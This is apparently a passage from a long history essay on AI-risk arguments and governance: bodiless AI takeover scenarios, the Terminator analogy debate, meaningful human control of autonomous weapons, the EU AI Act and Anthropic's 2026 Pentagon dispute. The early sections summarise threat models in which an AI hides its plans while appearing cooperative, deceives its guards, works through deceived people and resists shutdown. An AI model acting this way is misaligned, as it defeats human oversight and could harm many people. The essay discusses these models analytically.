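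Bostrom (2014) developed the argument at book length in *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group, lists six skills that Bostrom thought would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. None of these skills requires a body. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build a system that gradually takes over the work of improving itself. It then prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and acts openly once it no longer needs to hide.

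Bostrom considered withholding a body as a safety measure. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) reports that he thought limits like denying an AI internet access or "physical manipulators such as robotic arms" might help at first. He did not expect them to work for long, because the system might trick the people guarding it.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who had joined the campaign against killer robots, gave the example of existing programs that social media companies use to choose what each person sees. These programs are designed to get the most clicks. They can do this by learning what people like, but also by gradually changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. The programs have no body and act only through a screen. Russell inferred this effect on people from how the programs learn, so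 it is plausible but not measured.

### Acting through other people's hands

The argument holds that an AI could act in the world without a body, much as a person can without leaving a bedroom. That person can earn money online, rent a warehouse, hire a driver and order machine tools without ever meeting the landlord or the driver.

To act in the physical world without a body, an AI system would need a network connection, enough skill to earn or steal money, and some way to spend it. It could then pay, persuade or deceive people into doing physical work. It could also send commands to machines that others own, such as cars, factory robots or drones. Its reach would depend on what people had already connected to networks, so withholding a robot body would not be enough to make it safe. People already do all of this remotely, and software agents now do some of it. The dispute is about whether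 an AI could combine these steps into a long plan and carry it out while people tried to stop it.

Yudkowsky's best-known example is much more extreme. An AI orders custom biological material by email and gets an unsuspecting person to assemble it into microscopic machinery, which then builds more. Nobody has made such machinery, and critics who find the example absurd may also reject the general argument.

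Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* tries to make the argument without assuming superintelligence. Its author, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagines a system that can do only what a skilled person working remotely can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so the company that trained it could then run many copies on the same computers. Karnofsky estimates that it could run "several hundred million" for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

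He then compares these copies to a huge and growing number of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most readers would presumably find that alarming, even though none of the attackers could physically touch anyone. However, the number of copies depends on uncertain forecasts of computing costs, and he assumes that the copies would cooperate against humans, leaving the question of why they would do so to later posts.

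### Slow hands and power switches

The simplest objection is that a chatbot can only talk. The economist Noah Smith once argued that a language model could destroy humanity only by persuading people to destroy themselves, which he thought unlikely, or by teaching them how. He revisits the point in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. But the argument that dangerous AI needs no body doesn't require anyone to agree to a catastrophe, because people could help without knowing it, such as a supplier who accepts an order or a hired worker who believes an innocent explanation.

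Yudkowsky anticipated a second objection, that a mind can affect the world only as fast as hands can move, however fast it thinks. He imagined a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one and completes a year of thought in 31 seconds. To that mind, a week's wait for a parcel would feel like more than 19,000 years. He answered that the mind would use this time to find faster tools, and that chemical reactions happen far more quickly than anything people do by hand.

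This reply works better for design than for discovery. Thought alone cannot reveal the result of an experiment that nobody has run, and a drug trial takes as long as the disease takes to respond. *The Power of Intelligence* adds that even a mind without limits may be unable to predict some things, including the behaviour of a human brain, beyond a certain point. That would be a particular problem for an AI without a body, which would depend on people to act for it. Still, fraudsters succeed without predicting exactly what their victims will do.

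The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that more intelligence would bring a matching increase in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans control of the planet, but Davis replied that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had brought no such control. He suggested that an AI might be to humans what an elephant is to a mouse, rather than what a human is to a mouse. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who takes the risk seriously, has similar doubts about a more recent version of the argument. In his review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he is much less confident of disaster than they are, and he finds it hard to accept the AI's step from robot factories to devices that consume the earth's surface within days.

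People might also change the rules. When the *Superintelligence* reading group discussed an AI that made a fortune trading shares, one member thought governments would close the exchanges and make buyers sign paper forms in person. Another was more worried about an AI that ran a shipping company, because it would be able to deal with the physical world. So even some of Bostrom's readers thought control of physical equipment made a difference.

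The most familiar objection is that people can switch a program off. Bostrom answered it in an interview with Miles, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. An AI whose only goal is to make paper clips would realise that people might switch it off, which would mean fewer paper clips, so it would have a reason to stop them even without a survival instinct. Russell made the same point about a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is switched off. Bostrom added that a system too weak to resist might hide its plans until it was strong enough. Cold Takes concedes that the threat of unplugging would make things harder for hostile AIs, but expects many of them to find servers that people could not easily shut down, perhaps with human help.

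Russell's proposed remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose it assigns a plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for an owner who knows whether the plan is good and will switch it off only if the plan is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine therefore does best by leaving the switch alone. This works only if engineers build the machine this way, it remains uncertain, and the owner judges well.

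These objections are strongest against the claim that an AI could quickly take over the world. They hardly affect the more modest claim that software can do serious harm without a body. By the end of 2010, programs far short of superintelligence had already done such harm. Stuxnet had wrecked centrifuges, and a selling program had helped set off a market crash.

### The dispute over the Terminator

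In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that when he introduced the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first responded by mentioning the Terminator, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thought they treated the films rather like historical cases, though he didn't accuse them of believing the films, and began by asking whether the future would resemble one of them. That made them think about robot armies and who would win, and they never got to the question of how designers should choose a machine's goals.

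Others complained that the films made them look foolish. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in March 2021 that "crazy sci-fi" about robots with guns had damaged work on AI risk, because people who thought of such stories found the whole idea ridiculous. Yudkowsky had told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018 that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who illustrated every article with a Terminator. The campaigners who disowned Skynet in 2012 had feared the same ridicule. Although these people know what interviewers ask them, they cannot know how many officials stopped listening because of a film.

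skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, thought this was a mistake. *The Terminator* contains the two ideas that matter most: people may build an AI more powerful than they are, and it may not share their goals. Nor does Skynet act out of hatred, as critics of the comparison often say. In the first film it decides that all humans are a threat, and in the second it attacks after its operators try to pull the plug. That is the same motive as Bostrom's paper-clip maker has.

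skluug also thought that films could help a cause. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity, has said that political support for tracking asteroids coincided with the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. But a comet had also struck Jupiter a few years earlier, in full view of astronomers, and nothing comparable had happened with AI.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias, whose interview with Piper had prompted the post, agreed with skluug in April 2022. His Slow Boring article *The case for Terminator analogies* recommends Skynet, "not the killer androids", as an introduction to the risk. Yglesias thought the films also captured the politics. The heroes destroy the company developing Skynet, but the third film reveals that this only delayed it. He found this realistic because rival armed forces would not simply give up such research. But he was not sure that public awareness would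 do much to solve the problem.

Yglesias also criticised a BBC article that played down the danger partly because AI systems were "a long way off being able to control a body". He called this a red herring, since Skynet does most of its killing with nuclear missiles. The article is a rare written example of the mistake that critics of the robot image fear, which is taking comfort from AI's lack of a body, but one example cannot show how common the mistake was. The article also made the better argument that a program built to play Go is very different from a general intelligence.

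In a follow-up post, skluug conceded that the "most glaring hole" in the original was its failure to address the killer robots. Commenters had pointed out that the Terminator films make androids look like the source of the danger and spend hours showing people fighting them, which suggests that humans could win or could avoid the problem by not building robot soldiers. skluug was not greatly troubled, reasoning that an attack by humanoid robots is unlikely but easy to picture, while a listener told only that the danger is not like the Terminator may remember nothing.

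The follow-up also withdrew a claim that it was dishonest to reject the comparison. One commenter had argued that busy people decide quickly whether an idea is worth considering, and that engineers and policy staff were especially likely to dismiss anything that sounded like a film. Another had found that the comparison made the risk feel real to people. Both could be right about the people they had met, in which case the comparison might persuade the public but put off officials. Nobody in the exchange had tested this, although one commenter suggested focus groups.

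### Advanced AI in government documents

Officials had come across the argument by October 2016, when the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report described how machines might design better machines until people could no longer understand or control them, and it warned of "havoc" if computers controlled many critical systems. This is a danger from networked software, and the passage does not mention robots. It notes that the scenario had long been a subject of science fiction.

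The White House nevertheless concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and thought the best preparation was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety. It also recommended that officials monitor progress towards important milestones. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard lists an objection from the following month that the White House had underestimated AI's impact.

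President Obama gave much the same reasons in an interview with *Wired* that October. He said he had told his national security team not to worry too much yet about machines taking over the world, and to worry more about hostile people breaking into computer systems. He joked that someone should stay close to the power cord. He also mentioned an algorithm that might work out how to launch nuclear missiles, so he evidently pictured the danger as software.

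The argument had a small effect on research policy. A federal research plan published alongside the White House report included a passage on long-term safety that called for work on systems that rewrite their own software. The passage recommended research on how to confine such systems during testing and how a machine could learn what people value. The plan set priorities but placed no duties on developers.

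In April 2018 a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*. The committee thought a non-specialist might well picture AI as a humanoid robot, murderous or not, or as a clever disembodied voice, and that both pictures were far from reality. It discussed superintelligence but concluded that the real risks were more mundane, though still pressing. Most of the report covered topics such as data, jobs, bias and whether people could understand a program's decisions.

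The Lords' report suggests that the robot image could have opposite effects on attention to two kinds of software. In trying to correct the film version of AI, the committee directed attention to programs that banks and hospitals were already using. But it grouped superintelligence with the robots, as something people should worry about less. The committee might have reached the same view of superintelligence without the films, because many of its expert witnesses held it too.

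The British government's position had shifted slightly by September 2021, when its *National AI Strategy* said the government took seriously the long-term risk of general AI that does not share human goals. The strategy gave the Office for AI the job of coordinating how departments assessed such risks, but proposed no law on the subject.

### Other reasons for waiting

The weakness of existing systems explains this record better than the robot image does. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, but it could not hold a conversation, let alone hire a driver. Anyone who wanted to show a minister the danger that year would have had to use a thought experiment. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden 2023), a history of research on catastrophic risks from AI, still describes those risks as more likely to come from future systems than from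 present ones.

Many experts also advised against alarm. In September 2016 a panel for Stanford University's long-running study of AI found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humanity. That year Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. The median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Officials could reasonably conclude that they had time, although 5% is a high probability for an outcome that bad. AI researchers also had a history of overpromising, and Yudkowsky admitted that his field had a reputation for failing to deliver.

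Bostrom told Miles in 2014 that "maybe six people" were working full time on how to control a superintelligent system, and Asterisk's *A Field Guide to AI Safety* calls the research a fringe field "until very recently". Ridicule may have kept some people out, in which case the robot image indirectly helped keep the field small. But the subject was also speculative and offered young researchers little prospect of a career.

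The argument's proponents asked little of governments. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky expected regulation of supercomputers to do little good and thought the whole AI community would fight it. He preferred technical work by a small group, because he thought raising $100 million would be easier than building a worldwide political movement. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce. Bostrom told Miles that attempts to slow computer science as a whole would probably be futile, and asked for more researchers.

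Campaigners against killer robots had gone to Geneva to demand a ban. In the 2014 discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader proposed treaty talks on AI, like those on landmines and cluster bombs. Another replied that it might be best if large states kept ignoring superintelligence, because they would probably race to build it if they noticed how useful it could be.

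## What the weapons debate passed on to the governance of software

Campaigners against killer robots have not won a treaty, but they developed an account of human control, drew AI researchers into politics and gained diplomatic experience. If people later used any of this to govern software, attention to robots helped that effort as well as distracting from it.

A software rule's resemblance to an older demand about weapons is weak evidence that the weapons debate helped shape the rule. People who dislike the idea of machines making important decisions may well want a human in charge without having heard of killer robots. A text on software that cited the weapons debate would be better evidence, as would a person who had worked on both.

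### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a short paper on British policy by the London campaign group Article 36. Ministers had assured Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence document described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and one that could be legal. Article 36 replied that the assurance meant little until the government explained what control involved. It argued that setting a weapon's mission could not be enough, because somebody always does that.

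Article 36 named three requirements. The people responsible must have information about the target area, the likely effects and the reason why any object "has been suggested as a target". A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. These requirements apply to each individual attack, because one approval at the start of a long mission would not cover decisions that depend on later circumstances.

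None of these requirements mentions a robot. The information requirement even allows for a machine suggesting a target to a person, as decision-support software does. By this standard, an officer who approves a name on a list without knowing why the program chose it lacks meaningful control. The idea could therefore have covered targeting software from the beginning, although the campaign concentrated on weapons that act alone.

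UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, examined the phrase "meaningful human control" in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). Others had already spoken of human control, including the Pentagon, the Red Cross and the roboticists who met in Berlin in 2010, but UNIDIR credited Article 36 with the full phrase. It liked that governments and the public could understand the words without technical knowledge. The phrase also moved discussion away from forecasts about technology and towards who is responsible.

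Calls for human control were vague. Some people wanted control over each attack, while others thought careful design and reliable behaviour were enough, even if nobody approved individual targets. The analyst Paul Scharre pointed out that many existing weapons would fail one proposed minimum standard, though nobody objected to them. UNIDIR thought states could perhaps manage without a precise definition of human control, since the law of war does not define "unnecessary suffering" either.

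In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the theory of meaningful human control that was missing from the weapons debate. They adapted an existing theory of when people are morally responsible for what they do, and proposed two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it.

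Their civilian example was the self-driving car. A car that brakes for a child on foot but not for a child in a wheelchair fails the tracking condition, because its makers and owner want it to spare both. A car with a human driver can still fail the tracing condition if the driver has been told to watch the road but has never learned when the software is likely to fail, and the engineers don't know either.

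Article 36 wanted a person to start every attack, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory does not require anyone to approve each action. It is therefore much better suited to software that makes thousands of decisions an hour. It is also less strict, since a weapon that chose its own targets could in principle meet both its conditions.

In academic work, the idea of meaningful human control passed from weapons to civilian systems. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, states that the term was invented for autonomous weapons and is now used in many other contexts. It is harder to tell whether the idea also reached the law.

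### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output, and to stop the system with a button or similar control.

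| | Article 36 | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must understand | The target area, the effects, and why an object became a target | What the system can do, and their own responsibility for it | The system's abilities and limits, and how to interpret its output |
| When a person must act | At the start of every attack | Not specified | When intervention is needed; two people must usually confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it |
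| Who answers for the result | Those who assess the information and carry out the attack | At least one person involved in design or use | Left to other rules |

Article 14 is closer to the philosophers' version than to the campaigners', because a high-risk system can usually act without waiting for approval. Limited documentary evidence links it to both. On 9 March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published a statement on AI and robotics. It said that meaningful human control was first suggested for weapons, and discussed it as a principle for autonomous systems generally. Van den Hoven was a member of the group.

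The Commission invited applications for its expert group on AI the same day, and wanted the group to build on the statement. The group's 2019 guidelines listed human agency and oversight first among seven requirements, and included autonomous weapons among their concerns. The AI Act's preamble refers to these guidelines.

This evidence is stronger than a resemblance, but it doesn't show that Article 14 would have been different without the weapons debate. The experts preferred the word "oversight", and they had other sources for the idea. France had restricted fully automated decisions since 1978. In 2017 Europe's data-protection authorities advised that human involvement in a decision must be meaningful, not a token gesture, and come from someone with the authority to change the result. That advice, which concerned decisions such as loans, is at least as close to Article 14 as anything in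 the campaigners' papers.

Other parts of Article 14 probably come from engineering. Psychologists studied automation bias in pilots in the 1990s, long before diplomats discussed it in connection with weapons. The stop button resembles the emergency stop that EU law has long required on machinery. If it came from that requirement, this rule for software derives from physical machines such as factory presses rather than from killer robots.

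The weapons debate seems to have given European officials one of several arguments for human oversight. The AI Act would probably have required oversight anyway, because data-protection law had already established the principle.

### Researchers who learned to protest

The campaign also brought together people who could apply their experience elsewhere. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveys six years of political action by AI researchers and technology workers, starting with the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. Belfield considers the launch a key moment in forming an "epistemic community", political scientists' term for a network of experts who share beliefs and policy aims, and whose knowledge gives them authority with officials.

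The researchers' 2015 letter against autonomous weapons was an early success. In April 2018, 50 researchers threatened to stop working with KAIST, a leading South Korean university, because they believed one of its centres was helping the arms company Hanwha Systems build such weapons. KAIST soon made clear it would not develop autonomous weapons.

That spring, Google employees extended the protest to military software. In April, about 3,000 of them signed a letter objecting to the company's part in the Pentagon's Project Maven, which analysed drone video but did not fire weapons. In June, Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract and published principles for its work on AI. In October, it dropped out of bidding for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

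Employees soon used the same method against software with no military purpose. In 2018, Google employees wrote another open letter, this time against Project Dragonfly, a plan for a censored Chinese search engine. That November, 20,000 employees and contractors joined a one-day strike over sexual harassment. Concern about weapons was clearly part of this wave of protest, but Belfield explains the workers' success mainly by their bargaining power. Companies were short of AI specialists regardless of any concern about killer robots, and some specialists with little experience earned between $300,000 and $500,000 a year.

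It is also hard to show that the campaign led researchers to worry about other kinds of AI, because the Future of Life Institute published its letter on AI in general before its letter on weapons. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, later sat on the EU's expert group, but his interest in the dangers of AI began before the campaign and went well beyond weapons. The two causes seem to have developed together, with the weapons letters adding to an existing network. The institute published another open letter in March 2023, this time about large language models.

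Stuart Russell is a clearer case of someone learning from the weapons debate. In Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls first following "the standard policy script": dozens of presentations, hundreds of media interviews and events, and a delegation of scientists to the White House. He learned from this that competing interests matter more in arms control than the merits of an argument.

In late 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark, another of the institute's founders, invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. They discussed banning only weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload, as states had done in 1868 when they agreed to ban exploding ammunition under 400 grams. This would have stopped swarms of tiny drones while letting the major powers build autonomous submarines and fighter aircraft. Russell thought it better than nothing, but worried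 that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill. Scientists who had started by asking for a code of conduct were now judging what a military power might accept, a skill that is useful in negotiations about any kind of AI.

Belfield was unsure that the researchers' influence would last, because universities were training more specialists, which would make each one easier to replace, and a larger community might agree on less. Belfield also wrote that employees, managers and the government each had a veto over the militarisation of AI, so companies would not work widely with the armed forces unless all three agreed. The employees' veto did not last at Google, which in February 2025 removed from its AI principles the promise not to develop AI for weapons.

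### Whether weapons are good practice

In 2020, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made the most explicit case that work on autonomous weapons prepares people to govern more advanced AI. He was writing for readers concerned about threats to humanity's survival, some of whom doubted that the institute should spend time on weapons.

Aguirre thought autonomous weapons and advanced AI posed similar problems. Countries may race to build either technology because each fears coming second. In both cases people may lose control of systems they cannot predict, and the danger comes from incompetence in early versions and competence in later ones. Civilian bodies such as the OECD usually leave military matters aside to make agreement easier, so their members get no practice in handling the rivalries that would matter most in a race for advanced AI. Talks on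 weapons would provide that practice. Autonomous weapons were also unpopular and had few strong commercial interests behind them, so Aguirre expected them to be the easiest subject for military powers to agree on.

He considered only AI combined with physical arms, and set aside cyberweapons and software that helps people identify targets. Negotiators could have learned from this how to deal with rival governments, but they would have learned less about inspecting a system that its owner can copy to another server in minutes.

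Others thought the effort should go elsewhere. After Elon Musk and more than 100 other experts appealed to the UN in August 2017, Kyle Bogosian argued that people trying to do the most good should not work to stop autonomous weapons. Critics of Aguirre's argument asked whether the landmine treaty had taught anyone much that would help with advanced AI. One saw at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful system would come from work on science or commercial services, for which a treaty on warfare might be the wrong tool. The same critic doubted that keeping a person in the loop would help if that person simply approved everything. A pointless rule might also turn AI companies against regulators and make it harder to pass better rules.

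Aguirre answered that one agreement makes the next easier rather than using up limited goodwill. He thought the ban on biological weapons was a better comparison than the landmine treaty. But he accepted that if advanced AI came mostly from private companies, with governments in a secondary role, work at bodies like the OECD would be more relevant. Companies have built the most capable systems so far, which supports his critics on this point.

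The Geneva talks are a bigger problem for the argument, because they have not produced the success that Aguirre hoped later negotiators could copy. Negotiators can also learn from failure, but campaigners hardly needed these talks to learn that a single opponent can block a consensus. They had already gone outside the CCW to get the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions.

Autonomous weapons and software-only AI competed to some extent for attention. According to *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, some people called the film *Slaughterbots* a distraction from the real danger, AI that keeps improving itself. The paper concluded that drone swarms alone were unlikely to threaten humanity's survival, though autonomous weapons could add to the danger. By 2024 the complaint had reversed. *Position*, a paper on AI-powered weapons for machine-learning researchers, observed that the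 weapons had lately received little attention compared with superintelligent AI. This is an impression rather than a count, but it suggests that robots were no longer drawing attention away from software, at least among AI researchers.

### Digital dehumanisation

By 2021 the Stop Killer Robots campaign itself was deliberately connecting weapons with civilian software, using the term "digital dehumanisation". Its *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022) defines this as a process that reduces people to data, which is then used to make decisions or take actions that harm them. The process removes or replaces human responsibility and deprives people of dignity. The campaign does not object to every automated decision, but thinks they all carry some risk of digital dehumanisation.

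In a campaign essay, *Digital Dehumanisation*, Isabelle Jones placed smart houses, facial recognition and predictive policing on a spectrum of increasing automation, with autonomous weapons at the far end. A weapon that fires at anyone who matches a profile treats people much as a program does when it sorts suspects or benefit claimants, though with worse consequences. Stop Killer Robots' *Emerging tech and AI* adds that police and border guards, as well as armies, may use such weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that digital dehumanisation became a central theme when 68 campaigners from 29 countries met in Costa Rica in early 2023.

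The new term also helped with the campaign's oldest problem, which was that killer robots sounded like science fiction. Campaigners had once disowned Skynet for this reason. Now they could make the robots more believable by pointing to software that people had already encountered. SGI, a Buddhist organisation in the campaign, says it presents killer robots as part of present-day reality instead of an abstract problem of the future.

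It is less clear that the weapons debate contributed anything to the critics of civilian software. Stop Killer Robots seems to have drawn on their work at least as much as it added to it. Its series of interviews and articles, *Digital Dehumanisation*, featured Amnesty International, which was campaigning against facial recognition, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group. Both already worked on surveillance. The worry about reducing people to data is older still, going back to at least the 1990s, when the European Commission warned about judging people by their "data shadow".

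For several years, Stop Killer Robots kept the same main demand. Jones wanted a treaty to ban systems that use sensors to target people, and did not propose new rules for the other technologies on the spectrum. The campaign asked for more in 2025, when the UN Secretary-General was collecting views on military AI. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* argued that a treaty on autonomous weapons "alone may not be enough", and called for strong rules on automated harm in civilian life as well as in war.

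The submission was most specific about decision-support software. The campaign saw little difference between an autonomous weapon and a program that picks targets with only nominal human approval. It wanted states to adapt many of the principles they had developed for autonomous weapons to these programs. This direct transfer from the weapons debate to software is so far only a proposal.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

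In 2026 Anthropic, the software company that develops the Claude language models, went to court after trying to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. It had relaxed its terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on the appeals court's opinion.

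In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered it to include an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant risk to the department's supply chain. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered that Anthropic's products be removed as soon as practical and within 180 days.

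The failure to agree on a weapons treaty affects what a software contract for "any lawful use" permits. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's directive allows them with senior approval. If the United States had joined a ban, such a contract would have excluded the banned weapons without a special clause. Anthropic was using a contract to set a limit that governments had not agreed on.

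Anthropic's wording resembles the UN's term, but the company could have taken the idea from campaigners, its own employees or the general debate about military AI. The dispute does show that concern about killer robots need not displace concern about software, since the company put mass surveillance next to autonomous warfare in the same contracts. It also reverses the situation Belfield described in 2020, in which Google employees had resisted military work that their managers wanted. At Anthropic the managers themselves refused, and the government penalized the company for refusing.

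Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon was entitled to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's decision by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the decision. The judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

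Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Pentagon's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that other American firms could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

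The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

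## How governments turned to software-only AI after 2022

Language models had little place in public policy before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within two months ChatGPT had 100 million users, according to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Officials could now type a question and read the answer, so they no longer needed a thought experiment to understand what powerful software might do.

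The first regulators to act used existing laws. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It cited the GDPR, a law whose origins had nothing to do with robots. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after giving people more information and more control over their data.

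Some officials had noticed general-purpose AI before the public did. EU governments began discussing it in late 2021, a few months after the European Commission proposed an AI Act without separate rules for it. On 6 December 2022 they agreed on a position that would extend some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI. ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier, so it cannot have prompted a text that took more than a year to negotiate. It probably had more influence on other politicians, by persuading them that the subject was urgent.

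### What the scientists warned about

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had hosted the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers, who included Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, take all their jobs, or eventually outsmart and replace them. They did not mention robots or weapons. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause, but no government imposed one.

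Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not explain how extinction might happen. The centre's website listed eight kinds of risk and put weapons first, but its examples of weapons were AI in air combat, chemical weapons and automated cyberattacks, not humanoid robots.

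Good and Yudkowsky had made similar arguments long before. In 2023, famous scientists and company heads repeated them about a kind of product that millions of people were using, and governments listened.

In 2018 the Royal Society had feared that humanoid robots would overshadow harms that were already happening, and in 2023 critics said much the same about the risk of extinction. Before Britain's AI summit that autumn, more than 100 unions, charities and experts complained to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the event neglected the people AI was already affecting. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, argued that if an old man loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, the threat is existential for him. Oldenburg and Papyshev find the same split in policy between a camp that seeks central control of future systems and another, which influenced the AI Act, that emphasises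 present harm. Both camps worried about software, so present harms no longer competed mainly with robots for attention.

### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Britain held its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that focused on the most capable general-purpose models. It expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and warned that misuse or loss of control of the models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It did not mention robots or autonomous weapons.

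On the day the summit opened, a UN committee in New York approved the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, with 164 votes in favour. Governments evidently dealt with both subjects in the same week, though mostly through different ministries.

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute at the time of the summit. The British institute's tests, none of which required a robot, examined whether leading models could help with chemistry and biology that might be misused, carry out cyberattacks or work as agents, and how easily people could get around their safeguards. In February 2025 the British government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its purpose, which included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime but not bias, so attention shifted from some software harms to others.

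### The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's rules on general-purpose models nearly failed for commercial reasons. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for developers of large models and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect young European companies. Negotiators reached a compromise in December. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

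Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how they built and tested a model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations, they must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks they find, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

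The Act's preamble lists dangers such as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, discrimination, and models that copy themselves. It also lists a model's ability to "control physical systems" and interfere with critical infrastructure. Physical machines appear here only as things that software might operate, much as they do in the argument that dangerous AI needs no body. The Act still excludes AI used only for military purposes.

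In 2025 California adopted a law on the most capable AI models, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents. One of these risks is that a model, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", commits a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as theft or murder if a human did it. The wording resembles the campaigners' demand for meaningful human control of weapons, but there is no evidence that legislators took it from them.

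### Separate talks for civilian and military AI

At the UN, governments divided AI by who uses it. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created, without a vote, a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits the activities of both to "the non-military domain", which excludes any use of AI by armed forces.

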